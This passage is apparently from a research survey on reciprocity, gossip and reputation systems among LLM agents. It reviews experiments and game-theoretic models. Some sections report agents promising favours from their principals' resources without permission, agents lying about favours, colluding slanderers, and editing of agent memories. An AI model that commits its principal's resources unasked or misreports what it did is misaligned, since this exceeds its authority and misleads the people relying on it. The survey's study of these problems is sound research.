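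Taraz and colleagues tested nine models ten times each. Of the 180 agents that represented Alice or Carol, 31 offered the other employee a favour without permission, such as reviewing her work or handing over notes. Claude Opus 5 made such offers most often, in 11 of 20 cases, followed by Qwen3.8-Flash with 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol made none. One agent working for Carol promised Alice access to meetings that Carol herself did not attend.

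In theories of reciprocity, whoever promises a favour also gives something up to provide it, and that limits what anyone will promise. Suppose B's agent asks for A's slot today and promises A one of B's slots tomorrow. B gains 3 today and loses 1 tomorrow, so the trade is worthwhile. But if the agent considers only today's job, it loses nothing by making the promise. It might promise ten slots as readily as one, and B would then lose 10 to gain 3.

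A also has to judge whether B's owner will keep a promise that B made. With a discount factor of 0.9, a guaranteed slot tomorrow is worth 2.7 to A today, so A should give up its own slot only if it thinks the owner is at least 37% likely to honour the deal. If the owner refuses, A will record a default by B and may stop helping the owner because of a debt the owner knew nothing about.

The offers in the simulated company almost never changed the outcome. The agent that gave way mentioned an offer among its reasons in only one run. The agents may have doubted the promises, but a review is also small compensation for having to work with a man who has harassed you. Few of the offers were real attempts at exchange. Claude Opus 5 mostly promised support whichever project the other employee got.

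Agents can use up a principal's resources by keeping promises as well as by making them. When a coding agent took a worse slot to honour a deal, its task had to wait. Kumar and colleagues point out that its principal had never approved the deal. The principal may gain overall if the agent's reputation brings better slots later, but the principal carries the risk.

### Repayment, helpfulness or miscalculation?

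If A gives B a slot worth 1 to A and gets nothing back at the time, A may expect B to repay it. But developers also train language models to be helpful, and A may have agreed simply because B asked. Or A may have made a mistake, for example by underestimating how long its own job would take. All three explanations fit a single favour. They differ in what A should do when the situation changes:

| Why A gave up the slot | A learns that B will leave tomorrow | B has refused A's recent requests | A learns what the slot is really worth to it |
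|---|---|---|---|
| It expects repayment | It stops helping | It helps less | It still helps if repayment would cover the loss |
| It has learned to be helpful | It still helps | It still helps | It still helps |
| It miscalculated | Little changes | Little changes | It stops helping |

It also has to be clear that A gave up something of value. On the shared machine, some agents that appeared to give way lost nothing by it. Agents that were about to lose a bid sometimes described their lower place in the queue as a concession, and others stopped bidding because they had too little time left to use a slot.

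The *Memory Curse* experiments are the best evidence that general helpfulness doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, because Liu and colleagues changed only what the agents could see. In the Public Goods Game, six of the seven models contributed at most 11% of the time when they could see no past rounds. When they could see one, five of those six contributed between 47% and 100% of the time. An agent that helped out of habit would have contributed either way. The seventh model, Mistral-7B, contributed 66% of the time without seeing any past rounds, which looks more like a habit of helping or a misunderstanding of the game.

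Cooperation between AI agents does not prove that they expect repayment. A language model tends to continue patterns in the text it reads, so an agent that sees a round of cooperation may cooperate again without considering what it will gain. When an agent plays against copies of itself, it is also hard to tell whether it is responding to its partner or making the same choice independently.

Kumar and colleagues found signs of both repayment and helpfulness. Besides making deals about later rounds, agents sometimes let a rival go first because the rival's deadline was close. Five of the eight models did this, in 3% to 7% of rounds. One of the five, Kimi K2.6, showed no reciprocity, so expected repayment probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

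An agent's written reasoning can also help show why it offers a favour. Taraz and colleagues examined 81 offers of favours that Qwen3.8-Flash made in a larger set of 60 runs. In 23 cases, the agent had considered what it could offer to get the other side to give way. Another 24 offers were meant to console whoever had to work with Bob, 20 were figures of speech, and nine were ways of saying thank you. Fewer than a third of the offers were therefore meant to win a concession, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain its actions.

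The size of a loss is weak evidence of its cause. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by a version of Claude, which employees goaded into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claude may have wanted to please its customers or may have misjudged its costs, and the sales figures would be the same either way. *Diagon* does not distinguish between these explanations either, because both sides in that market expect to profit from each trade.

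Telling an agent that its partner is about to leave would be a sharper test than removing the agent's memory. The agent could still read about every earlier deal and know what its slot was worth, but it could no longer expect that partner to repay a favour.

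## Do reputations sustain cooperation among AI agents?

If agent A gives up a slot to agent B and the two never meet again, B cannot repay A, so A gains only if other agents hear about the favour. Researchers can isolate this reputational motive by never pairing the same two agents twice.

### Ten generations of the donation game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied cooperation in groups of 12 copies of one language model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors became recipients in the next round. Each game lasted 12 rounds, but the agents did not know this, so they could not plan to stop giving in the last round.

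Before deciding, a donor saw how much the recipient held and a short chain of past donations. If A was the recipient, the donor saw who A had last given to and what share of A's resources it had given. If A had given to B, the donor also saw what B had given in the round before, and what B's recipient had given in the round before that. Vallinder and Hughes chose this information because they considered it the minimum agents needed to develop a rule that excuses justified refusals.

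In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each agent wrote itself a strategy before the game. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. The experiment lasted ten generations and was run five times for each model.

On average, only the groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations. GPT-4o agents gave less and less, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs some minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, but five runs are too few to establish that.

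Another version of the experiment let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude groups ended up richer with this option than without it, although they almost never used it. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It is not clear why the Claude agents became more generous. Selecting the richest agents favours stingy ones, unless donors give them less in return. Survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Claude may have written a more generous strategy each time it revised one, whether or not generosity made agents richer. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated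 Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different game by adding a comparison group without selection.

The ranking of companies' models also differs between studies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, although that study also used a different game.

### ALIGN: gossip in place of a central record

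Vallinder and Hughes supplied every donor with an accurate record. Agents with different owners may have no such record and would then have to tell each other what happened. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system called ALIGN to which this applies. Only the donor and the recipient see a decision, and the recipient then describes it to everyone. No pair meets twice, and each agent alternates between giving and receiving.

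Zhu and colleagues first worked out when self-interested agents could cooperate under these rules. If A helps and everyone else does too, A gives up c now, receives b in its next round, gives up c in the one after, and so on. With a discount factor δ, this is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

If A refuses and nobody helps it again, A gets 0, so A does at least as well by helping if δ ≥ c/b. For the computing slots, the threshold is 1/3, lower than the 1/2 in the earlier models, because an agent that gives a slot now is certain to be the one asking next time.

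Without gossip, only the recipient knows what A did, and A will never meet that recipient again, so A should always refuse. Even with gossip, A should always refuse if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if all the others ignore the gossip and refuse, A does best by refusing too.

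The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip has the same weakness as image scoring. Agents help anyone with no reported refusals, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. If C refuses A because of A's record, as the strategy requires, A reports C, and C never receives help again. With δ = 0.9 and the values of the computing slots, C would give up a future worth almost 10 to save 1, so it should help A instead. Agents could avoid this with a standing rule, since the log names both agents.

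Zhu and colleagues had nine copies of a language model play a donation game with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99. They told the agents to care only about their own long-term payoff, and did not tell them to cooperate or build a reputation. After each decision, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a message of up to 150 words for a permanent public log.

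Some groups knew the game would end after 36 rounds, while others expected it to go on indefinitely. Both versions stopped after 36 rounds, by which time every pair had met once and each agent had made only four decisions as donor. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
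| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model when the game had no known end. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, respond more closely to incentives than chat models do. Their evidence comes from games with a known end, where helping isn't in an agent's interest. In those games, the four reasoning models helped less than 1% of the time on average and the chat models 38%. With gossip and no known end, the two types cooperated about equally, at 85% and 87%.

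Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 in both modes, which allows a closer comparison. It followed the incentives almost perfectly in each, so the chat models' average hides large differences between them. Results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied so much from run to run that their exact percentages mean little.

The agents' written explanations fit these results. One DeepSeek agent in reasoning mode wrote that it helped because refusing would save it 1 now but lose it 5 each time it needed help later. A Gemini agent refused, saying that helping would bring no later reward, but it overlooked the public log.

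The wording of the gossip also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. In theoretical models of image scoring, everyone already knows what a score means, but these agents had to agree on its meaning as they played.

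Gossip also helped in a more complicated game, in which an investor hands over money that triples in value and the recipient decides how much to return. DeepSeek's reasoning mode invested nothing without gossip and 70% of its resources with it. Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without it. Pairs could meet again in this game, so investors may have expected the same partner to repay them later.

### RepuNet: reputations when agents choose their partners

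In many real systems, agents can return to partners they like and avoid the rest. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, studied this with 20 GPT-4o mini agents in a system called RepuNet. They told some agents to care about the group and others to look after themselves. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in words and scored it from −1 to 1. It also described and scored itself, based on how it thought others saw it. It could then pass on gossip and decide whether to keep the partner for future rounds.

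Ren and colleagues used three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save energy, and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
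| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left out those with low scores. But gossip made very little difference, which suggests that agents relied mainly on their own dealings with a partner. The results are therefore better evidence for direct reciprocity and partner choice than for indirect reciprocity.

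Agents without RepuNet also remembered past events, yet they rarely cooperated. They lacked a running assessment of each partner and a way to act on it. This lends some support to giving an agent a summary of its dealings with a partner as well as the full log, although the experiment changed several things at once.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive. Agents that share mainly praise can still identify good partners, but they cannot tell whether an agent without a record is new or bad.

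### Does a record change how agents treat strangers?

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on single decisions, so no partner could repay them. Each agent saw a stranger's image score, from −5 to +5, and a short history that matched the score. In half the trials, the agent also read that future partners would see its choice, and in the other half it read that the choice was anonymous.

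The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. The gap was 37 points for the two models trained mainly to follow instructions. Being watched raised cooperation by only 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others.

Self-interest cannot easily explain this pattern. In the game that Jung and colleagues used, an agent gains 2 by refusing a partner who helps and only 1 by refusing a partner who refuses. A self-interested agent whose choice has no later consequences should refuse everyone, and it gains most by refusing a partner with a good record. The reasoning models showed slight signs of this when their choices were anonymous, sometimes refusing strangers with a score of +5 more often than those with +4. Otherwise, the models seem to have treated a good record as a reason to help, even when helping could not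 benefit them.

An agent's individual record can also outweigh its group membership. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, divided agents into groups with arbitrary names and asked them to split ten points between two others, letting them keep some for themselves. In one test, each agent read a history in which groups generally favoured their own members, but one member of its own group had repeatedly given it 0 to 2 points and one outsider had given it 8 to 10.

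The 11 stronger of the 15 OpenAI models gave the outsider 1.3 to 8.9 points more. The four smallest still favoured their own group. These agents knew the candidates by name but did not see their group labels when deciding. When Chen displayed the labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favouring their own group.

This record showed how the candidates had treated the agent itself, so the result concerns favour accounts more than reputation. Another of Chen's tests comes closer to reputation. When the log showed that a member of the agent's group had cheated in a tournament, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing and treated the rest of the group much as before.

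Chen's results suggest that agents with public records also cooperate because they copy what they see. All 15 models favoured the other group after reading that their own group had done so. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in almost every live game, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which others had favoured theirs.

Copying could sustain cooperation in ALIGN, where the public log fills with praise for helpers, but it does not explain how cooperation starts, since the log is empty at first. The reasoning models refused to help from the beginning when they knew the game would end, and mostly helped when they did not know this. This suggests that they considered later rewards.

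### How do language models judge a refusal?

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 prompts, each describing a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient. Each prompt also stated whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and the model then had to call the donor good or bad. Pires and colleagues varied the names, the wording and the kind of help, and calculated how often each model approved of the donor in each of the four combinations of the donor's choice and the recipient's reputation.

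Except for Llama 2 7B, the models generally judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, which rules out Stern Judging, but they differed on whether refusing them was acceptable. This places most models between image scoring, which never excuses a refusal, and Simple Standing, which excuses any refusal of a bad recipient. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing.

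To test how these judgements would affect cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who all adopted one model's opinions. Each person could help everyone, help no one or help only those with a good reputation, and people tended to copy whoever earned the most. The figures below are for public assessment, with error rates of 1% and favours that gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up.

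| Assessment rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation | Models near the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% | Several newer models |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku and several older models |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% | None closely; Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B lie between it and image scoring |

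Small departures from a rule can reduce cooperation. GPT-4o judged actions towards bad recipients much as Simple Standing does, but it sometimes also approved of refusing to help good ones, and cooperation under its judgements was low. The order of the models changed when assessment was private. Cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's judgements but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, as theory predicts for Stern Judging and image scoring respectively.

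Pires and colleagues also told some models that their judgements could affect whether others helped, and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring, which produces less cooperation than either standing rule in the table if everyone shares the same opinions. The models may have shifted because condemning every refusal seems likely to encourage people to help.

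The models' judgements also depended on factors outside any assessment rule, including the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. Models were less consistent when the prompt didn't specify what the help was for. An agent that uses a language model to track reputations could therefore rate two agents differently for the same action.

### Does cooperation rise with the value of a favour?

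In theory, agents have more reason to help when the receiver gains more relative to what the giver loses. Vallinder and Hughes varied this by multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. With both multipliers, cooperation still rose among Claude agents, changed little among Gemini agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. The choice of model therefore mattered more than doubling the value of a favour, although theory suggests that at least some groups should have switched from refusing to helping.

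The ALIGN experiments indirectly support the theory, under which cooperation is worthwhile when δ ≥ c/b. Zhu and colleagues kept b/c at 5 and varied the discount factor δ, and cooperation generally rose as agents gave more weight to the future, especially in reasoning models. They did not test the effect of changing b/c, and neither did Ren and colleagues or Jung and colleagues, who also kept their payoffs fixed. Researchers could test it by fixing δ at 0.5 and varying the benefit. Cooperation should then become worthwhile once the recipient gains twice what the giver gives up.

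### Does it rise with the chance of being observed?

In ALIGN, four reasoning models never helped when nobody would hear about it, but helped at least 69% of the time when everybody would. Observation had a smaller effect in Jung and colleagues' experiment, which may be because the agents made a single decision and never met the future partners they had read about. The models in that experiment were also much smaller.

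None of these experiments gradually varied q, the chance that a partner knows an agent's record, so what happens between these extremes is unknown. Nowak and Sigmund's condition q > c/b implies a sharp threshold in q. ALIGN could test for this threshold if each donor saw only a random share of the messages about its recipient. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, self-interested agents should stop helping when that share falls to about 34%. A gradual decline in helping would suggest that agents respond to praise and blame without calculating what a reputation is worth.

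### Do agents excuse justified refusals?

Many models do this at least some of the time when asked for a verdict, but they are less reliable in groups. Wei and colleagues found that language models approved more of refusing help as punishment when they had richer social information, but did not fully follow the principle of helping only when every partner is good.

It is less clear whether agents excuse justified refusals when they decide whom to help. Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents the information to do so, a chain of past donations going back three steps, and cooperation fell when they cut the chain to one step. But agents may have used the longer chain for something else. One Claude agent in the tenth generation based its donation mainly on what the recipient had last given, and partly on what the recipient's previous partner had given before that.

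Suppose A gave B 30% of its resources. Under this strategy, A would receive about 56% of the donor's resources if B had earlier given 60%, but about 46% if B had given 10%. Under a standing rule, A would receive more in the second case, because giving little to a stingy partner is excusable. This agent seems to have used the extra information to estimate how generous the whole group was.

ALIGN also doesn't show whether agents excuse others for refusing to help an uncooperative agent. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, and the others gradually stopped helping it. But this agent also never gossiped, and in ALIGN only the recipient reports a refusal. Refusals to help it therefore went unreported, so the other agents had nothing to excuse.

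The four-agent example with the computing slots has yet to be tested. In it, the log records A's failed attempt to help as a refusal, C refuses to help A because of that record, and D must decide whether to help C. Researchers could run this with language models using the log from ALIGN, which names both parties to every decision. If D refuses C, a single error could spread through a group of AI agents as it does under image scoring, even if the model acting as D would call C's refusal justified when asked.

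## What happens when agents misreport favours?

A log can be wrong because a message was lost, as in the four-agent example, or because an agent lied. Suppose B asks A for a computing slot and A refuses. If A reports that it helped, and the others believe it, A keeps both its slot and its good reputation. A lie about a favour is called a misreport, and the giver, the receiver or a witness can make one.

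| Who lies | Example | What the liar gains |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | A refused B but claims to have helped, or gave one slot and claims two | A better reputation or a larger claim on B |
| Receiver | B got a slot from A but says that A refused | A smaller debt, or harm to a rival |
| Witness | D praises its ally A, or says that its rival A refused | Help for the ally, or less competition |

A receiver has more reason to lie in a favour account than under image scoring. In a favour account, every slot that B received from A counts against B, so B gains by denying it. Receiving help does not lower an agent's image score, so B would deny a favour only to harm A. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) contrasts accounts of work with reputation systems like eBay's on the same grounds, since a buyer who praises a seller on eBay does not look worse for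 it.

If only A and B keep track of the favours between them, neither can fool the other about whether a favour took place. If B denies that A gave it Monday's slot, A can stop helping B. But C didn't see the exchange, so it has only their conflicting reports to judge by.

### How many random errors can reputations withstand?

Suppose first that nobody lies but a fraction e of records is wrong at random. If A helps, its record is good with probability 1 − e. If A refuses, its record is good with probability e. Helping therefore raises A's chance of a good record by 1 − 2e. When A later asks for a slot worth b, its partner knows the record with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Under image scoring, helping pays roughly if

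q(1 − 2e)b > c

Without errors, this is the condition q > c/b from Nowak and Sigmund's model. For the computing slots with q = 0.8, it becomes 2.4(1 − 2e) > 1, so e must stay below about 29%. The limit is lower if favours are worth less or fewer partners know the record:

| Chance that a partner knows the record | Highest error rate if a slot is worth 3 | Highest error rate if a slot is worth 1.5 |
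|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% | Helping never pays |

The same factor, with μ in place of e, appears in the condition for Simple Standing and Stern Judging in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

The formula assumes that A will need help exactly once before it next has a chance to give. If instead each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, as in the earlier calculations, the limit for q = 0.8 falls from 29% to just under 25%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, that false good records are as common as false bad ones, and that all the other agents follow image scoring. It covers only one agent's incentive in a group that already cooperates, but under image scoring a single wrong record can spread from agent to agent, so cooperation may fail at much lower error rates.

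### Why lies do more damage than errors

Lies do not fall equally on helpers and refusers. Let x be the chance that an agent has a good record after helping, and y the chance that it has one after refusing. Helping then pays if

q(x − y)b > c

Random errors make x = 1 − e and y = e. But if a refuser can always claim to have helped and be believed, x and y are both 1. The left side is then zero, so A does better to refuse and lie. Making favours more valuable does not help, because even if a slot were worth 300 to the receiver, a liar's good record would bring in as much help as an honest agent's.

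If others believe a refuser's false claim with probability f, and every helper has a good record, the condition for helping becomes q(1 − f)b > c. For the computing slots with q = 0.8, agents still have a reason to help as long as others believe fewer than 58% of refusers' false claims.

Lying can also become more common over time. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) points out that a lying strategy spreads if it does better than an honest one, whereas models of noise usually treat the error rate as a fixed input.

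Cooperation can collapse even when agents gain nothing by lying. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) simulated groups of 100 agents that held private opinions of one another. Before dealing with each other, agents asked random peers about third parties and adopted the answers. At the start, 80% reported honestly. The rest followed randomly assigned rules, which included calling everyone good, calling everyone bad, and reporting the opposite of what they believed.

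Számadó and colleagues ran the simulation 1,700 times for each of four assessment rules, with favours worth one to five times what the giver lost. After 10,000 generations, cooperation survived in 96 runs under Simple Standing, 89 under Shunning, two under image scoring and none under Stern Judging. Starting with 90% honest agents made little difference.

The agents in this model neither gained nor lost by what they told others, so the share of honest agents rose and fell by chance. Honest agents also passed on lies they had heard. Once too many reputations were wrong, helpers could no longer find one another, and agents that refused to help anyone took over.

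### When does an agent gain by reporting honestly?

The basic model does not sustain honesty on its own. According to Számadó and colleagues, honesty can evolve if the speaker and listener share an interest, if lying harms the speaker in some way, or if listeners can check what they hear.

In *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, Nakamaru and Kawata (2004) simulated agents that met at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperated and started rumours about agents that had not. Others refused to cooperate but told everyone they were cooperative. Even though the same two agents seldom met twice, the liars could not take over from the agents that issued warnings unless true rumours were rare and false ones spread quickly.

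Agents could keep the liars out if they repeated only what they had heard from those who had cooperated with them, but not if they relied only on their own past experience. However, the liars in this model also refused to cooperate, which made them easy to identify. If an agent helped its partners but slandered its rivals, its partners would still repeat what it said.

Checking worked less well in an experiment with 234 students, described in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021). The students played the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and rated one another with happy, neutral or sad faces. Each student's earnings depended partly on having a better reputation than five rivals. After controlling for other factors, Samu and Takács found that students sent more negative messages about their rivals.

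In some sessions, the students could ask for a second opinion on the same person. This option reduced negative messages about rivals when little money depended on reputation, but not when a lot did. Cooperation averaged 31% in sessions with second opinions and 42% in those without. Second opinions may have lowered cooperation because each one replaced a message about somebody new, so students who asked for them heard about fewer people.

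Wu and colleagues examined shared interests. Suppose D tells C about A just before C decides whether to give A a slot. D has a stake in each of them, written s_A and s_C. A stake of 0.5 means that D gains half of whatever that agent gains, and a negative stake means that the two are rivals. If C gives up the slot, D's own payoff changes by

b·s_A − c·s_C = 3s_A − s_C

If this is positive, D wants C to help and should call A good. If it is negative, D should call A bad. A's actual behaviour does not appear in the formula, so D gives the same answer whether A is a helper or a refuser. For example, if D has an equal positive stake in A and C, it would always call A good, because the slot is worth more to A than to C.

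D has a reason to report honestly about both helpful and unhelpful agents only if its stake in A depends on how A behaves. The operator of the shared machine might have such a stake if it earns more when helpful agents stay and unhelpful ones leave.

Shared interests support honesty better when C wants to do whatever A does. Suppose A and C can each put 1 into a joint job that returns 3 to each if both contribute and nothing otherwise. An honest report from D lets C earn a profit of 2 when A will contribute and avoid a loss of 1 when A will not. D then does best by telling the truth in both cases, as long as it benefits when C does and is not A's rival.

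### How Drop-Edge removes the reward for lying

A system can also ignore reports from agents that stand to gain by them. Seuken and colleagues designed such a system, called Drop-Edge, for networks where users share files and report their own uploads and downloads. An agent with a slot to give away would use it as follows:

1. For its own past exchanges, the agent uses its own records.
2. It ignores every report from an agent that is asking for the slot. If one party to an exchange is asking, it uses only the other party's report. If both are asking, it leaves the exchange out.
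3. For exchanges between two agents that are not asking, it uses the larger of the two reported amounts.
4. It gives each asking agent a score for the help that has flowed from that agent to itself, minus the help that has flowed the other way. Help can flow directly or through other agents.

Suppose A and B have given each other five slots, A and C have given each other five, and B and C have given each other two. A now has a slot to spare, and both B and C ask for it. B gave C two slots but claims to have given five.

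BarterCast, an earlier system, would use the larger of the two reports and credit B with five. Some of B's help to C counts as help to A, because C has helped A in turn. This indirect credit cannot exceed the five slots that C has given A. The scores come out like this:

| | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| BarterCast, honest reports | (5 + 2) − (5 + 2) = 0 | (5 + 2) − (5 + 2) = 0 |
| BarterCast, B lies | (5 + 5) − (5 + 2) = 3 | (5 + 2) − (5 + 5) = −3 |
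| Drop-Edge, B lies | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

B's lie wins it the slot under BarterCast. Under Drop-Edge, A ignores everything that B and C say about each other, so they tie and A chooses at random. If only B had asked, A would have used C's report of two slots, and B's lie would again have had no effect. Drop-Edge ignores an agent's reports whenever that agent is asking for something, so the agent cannot raise its own score or lower a competitor's by lying.

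The system also discards true reports. If B really had given C five slots and received two, B would deserve A's slot, but A would still see a tie. When m randomly chosen agents out of n are asking, Drop-Edge loses an average of (m − 1)/(n − 1) of the information about an agent's net contribution. The loss is half when two of three agents are asking, 4% when five of 100 are, and less than 0.05% when 50 are in a file-sharing network of 100,000.

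Seuken and colleagues compared BarterCast and Drop-Edge in a simulated network of 100 agents, half of which did their share of the work only every other round. When 10% of all agents lied, each liar received at least three times as much as the other agents under BarterCast. Under Drop-Edge, cooperative agents received almost twice as much as those that shirked. When nobody lied, the information Drop-Edge discarded changed what cooperative agents received by less than 5%.

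Drop-Edge assumes that agents do not care who else gets help. If C is not asking for help itself, it can still exaggerate what its ally B has done, although B cannot gain more than C has given A. C also has no incentive to be accurate, because its report cannot affect its own score. Drop-Edge also fails against an agent that runs several fake identities and has them vouch for each other.

### Can AI agents tell who is lying?

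An AI agent that hears conflicting reports has to decide which to believe. Anthropic tested how Claude models do this in August 2026. In each episode, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

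Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that trusts every report and with a listener with perfect information. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The listener in this task could compare reports from several scouts, but it may have fewer reports when judging a favour. Anthropic's reference rule for spotting the liar excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. If A says that it gave B a slot and B denies it, there may be no third report. The listener could still check what A and B say about other favours against other agents' accounts, if those accounts exist.

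Making agents more suspicious in general would create a different problem, because an agent that dismissed every report it could not confirm would also dismiss the only honest witness to a favour. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, while individual agents held facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

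### What if someone edits an agent's own records?

Someone with access to an agent's memory can change its record of past favours. B might delete its refusals from A's log, hoping that A will start helping again. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small or older models. Each played 20 rounds against an opponent that always refused to cooperate. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the opponent's refusals from some histories, shortened others and left the rest unchanged.

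Cooperation fell from 27% to 22% after the researchers deleted the refusals, and from 25% to 20% in the games they left unaltered. Monoli and colleagues conclude that deleting the refusals made cooperation worse, but the nearly identical decline in the unaltered games does not support this.

The averages also include many agents that could not see any history, so deleting refusals could not have affected them. Yet their cooperation fell by 6 percentage points in the games with deletions and by 1 point in the unaltered games. Differences of about 5 points can therefore arise by chance, which makes it hard to detect a small effect of the deletions.

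Monoli and colleagues suggest that the agents kept refusing because they could still read their own earlier reasoning, which described the opponent as hostile. After the deletions, cooperation fell by 9 points among agents that had written reflections on the game and by 1 point among those that had not. If this explanation is right, B would have to remove its refusals from A's notes as well as from the log.

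Adding false favours may work better than deleting real refusals, since invented cooperation did make agents more cooperative in the *Memory Curse* experiments.

### How many lying raters can a shared record survive?

Agents can pool their reports to limit the effect of any single lie. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a system built for this purpose. Agents look up the reputation of a tool, data source or other agent before using it, then rate it from 0 to 1 afterwards.

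Cairn combines the average rating with a measure of confidence that grows with the number of ratings. If an agent has recently received n full-weight ratings that add up to S, its score is

score = [n/(n + 3)] × [(1 + S)/(2 + n)] + [3/(n + 3)] × ½

An agent without ratings has a score of 0.5. One rating of 0 lowers this to 0.458, so one agent giving a false rating can do little damage. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so the effect of a false rating also fades.

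The formula also shows when this protection fails. Suppose A has always helped, and honest agents rate it 1 while slanderers rate it 0. A's score is 0.56 with six honest ratings and four false ones, but falls to 0.44 with four honest and six false. If other agents refuse to deal with anyone who scores below 0.5, they will refuse A only when the false ratings outnumber the honest ones.

Chard and colleagues found a similarly sharp change when they simulated the system with scripted agents. Some were slanderers, which gave every peer a rating of 0. The system misjudged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it misjudged nearly all of them as the number of slanderers approached that of the honest raters. Groups of colluders, which praised their own members and gave everyone else a 0, also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

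Even if all ratings are honest, the way agents use reputation scores affects whether bad agents are detected. In another simulation, some agents always gave wrong answers to those who relied on them. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a system flags every bad agent and no good ones. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher reputation scores but sometimes chose others. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with agents above a cut-off, because agents below it received no further ratings.

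A strict cut-off could also trap an honest agent. If slander pushes A's score below it, nobody asks A for a slot, so A can't earn the honest ratings that would correct the score.

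## What happens when agents can reset their records?

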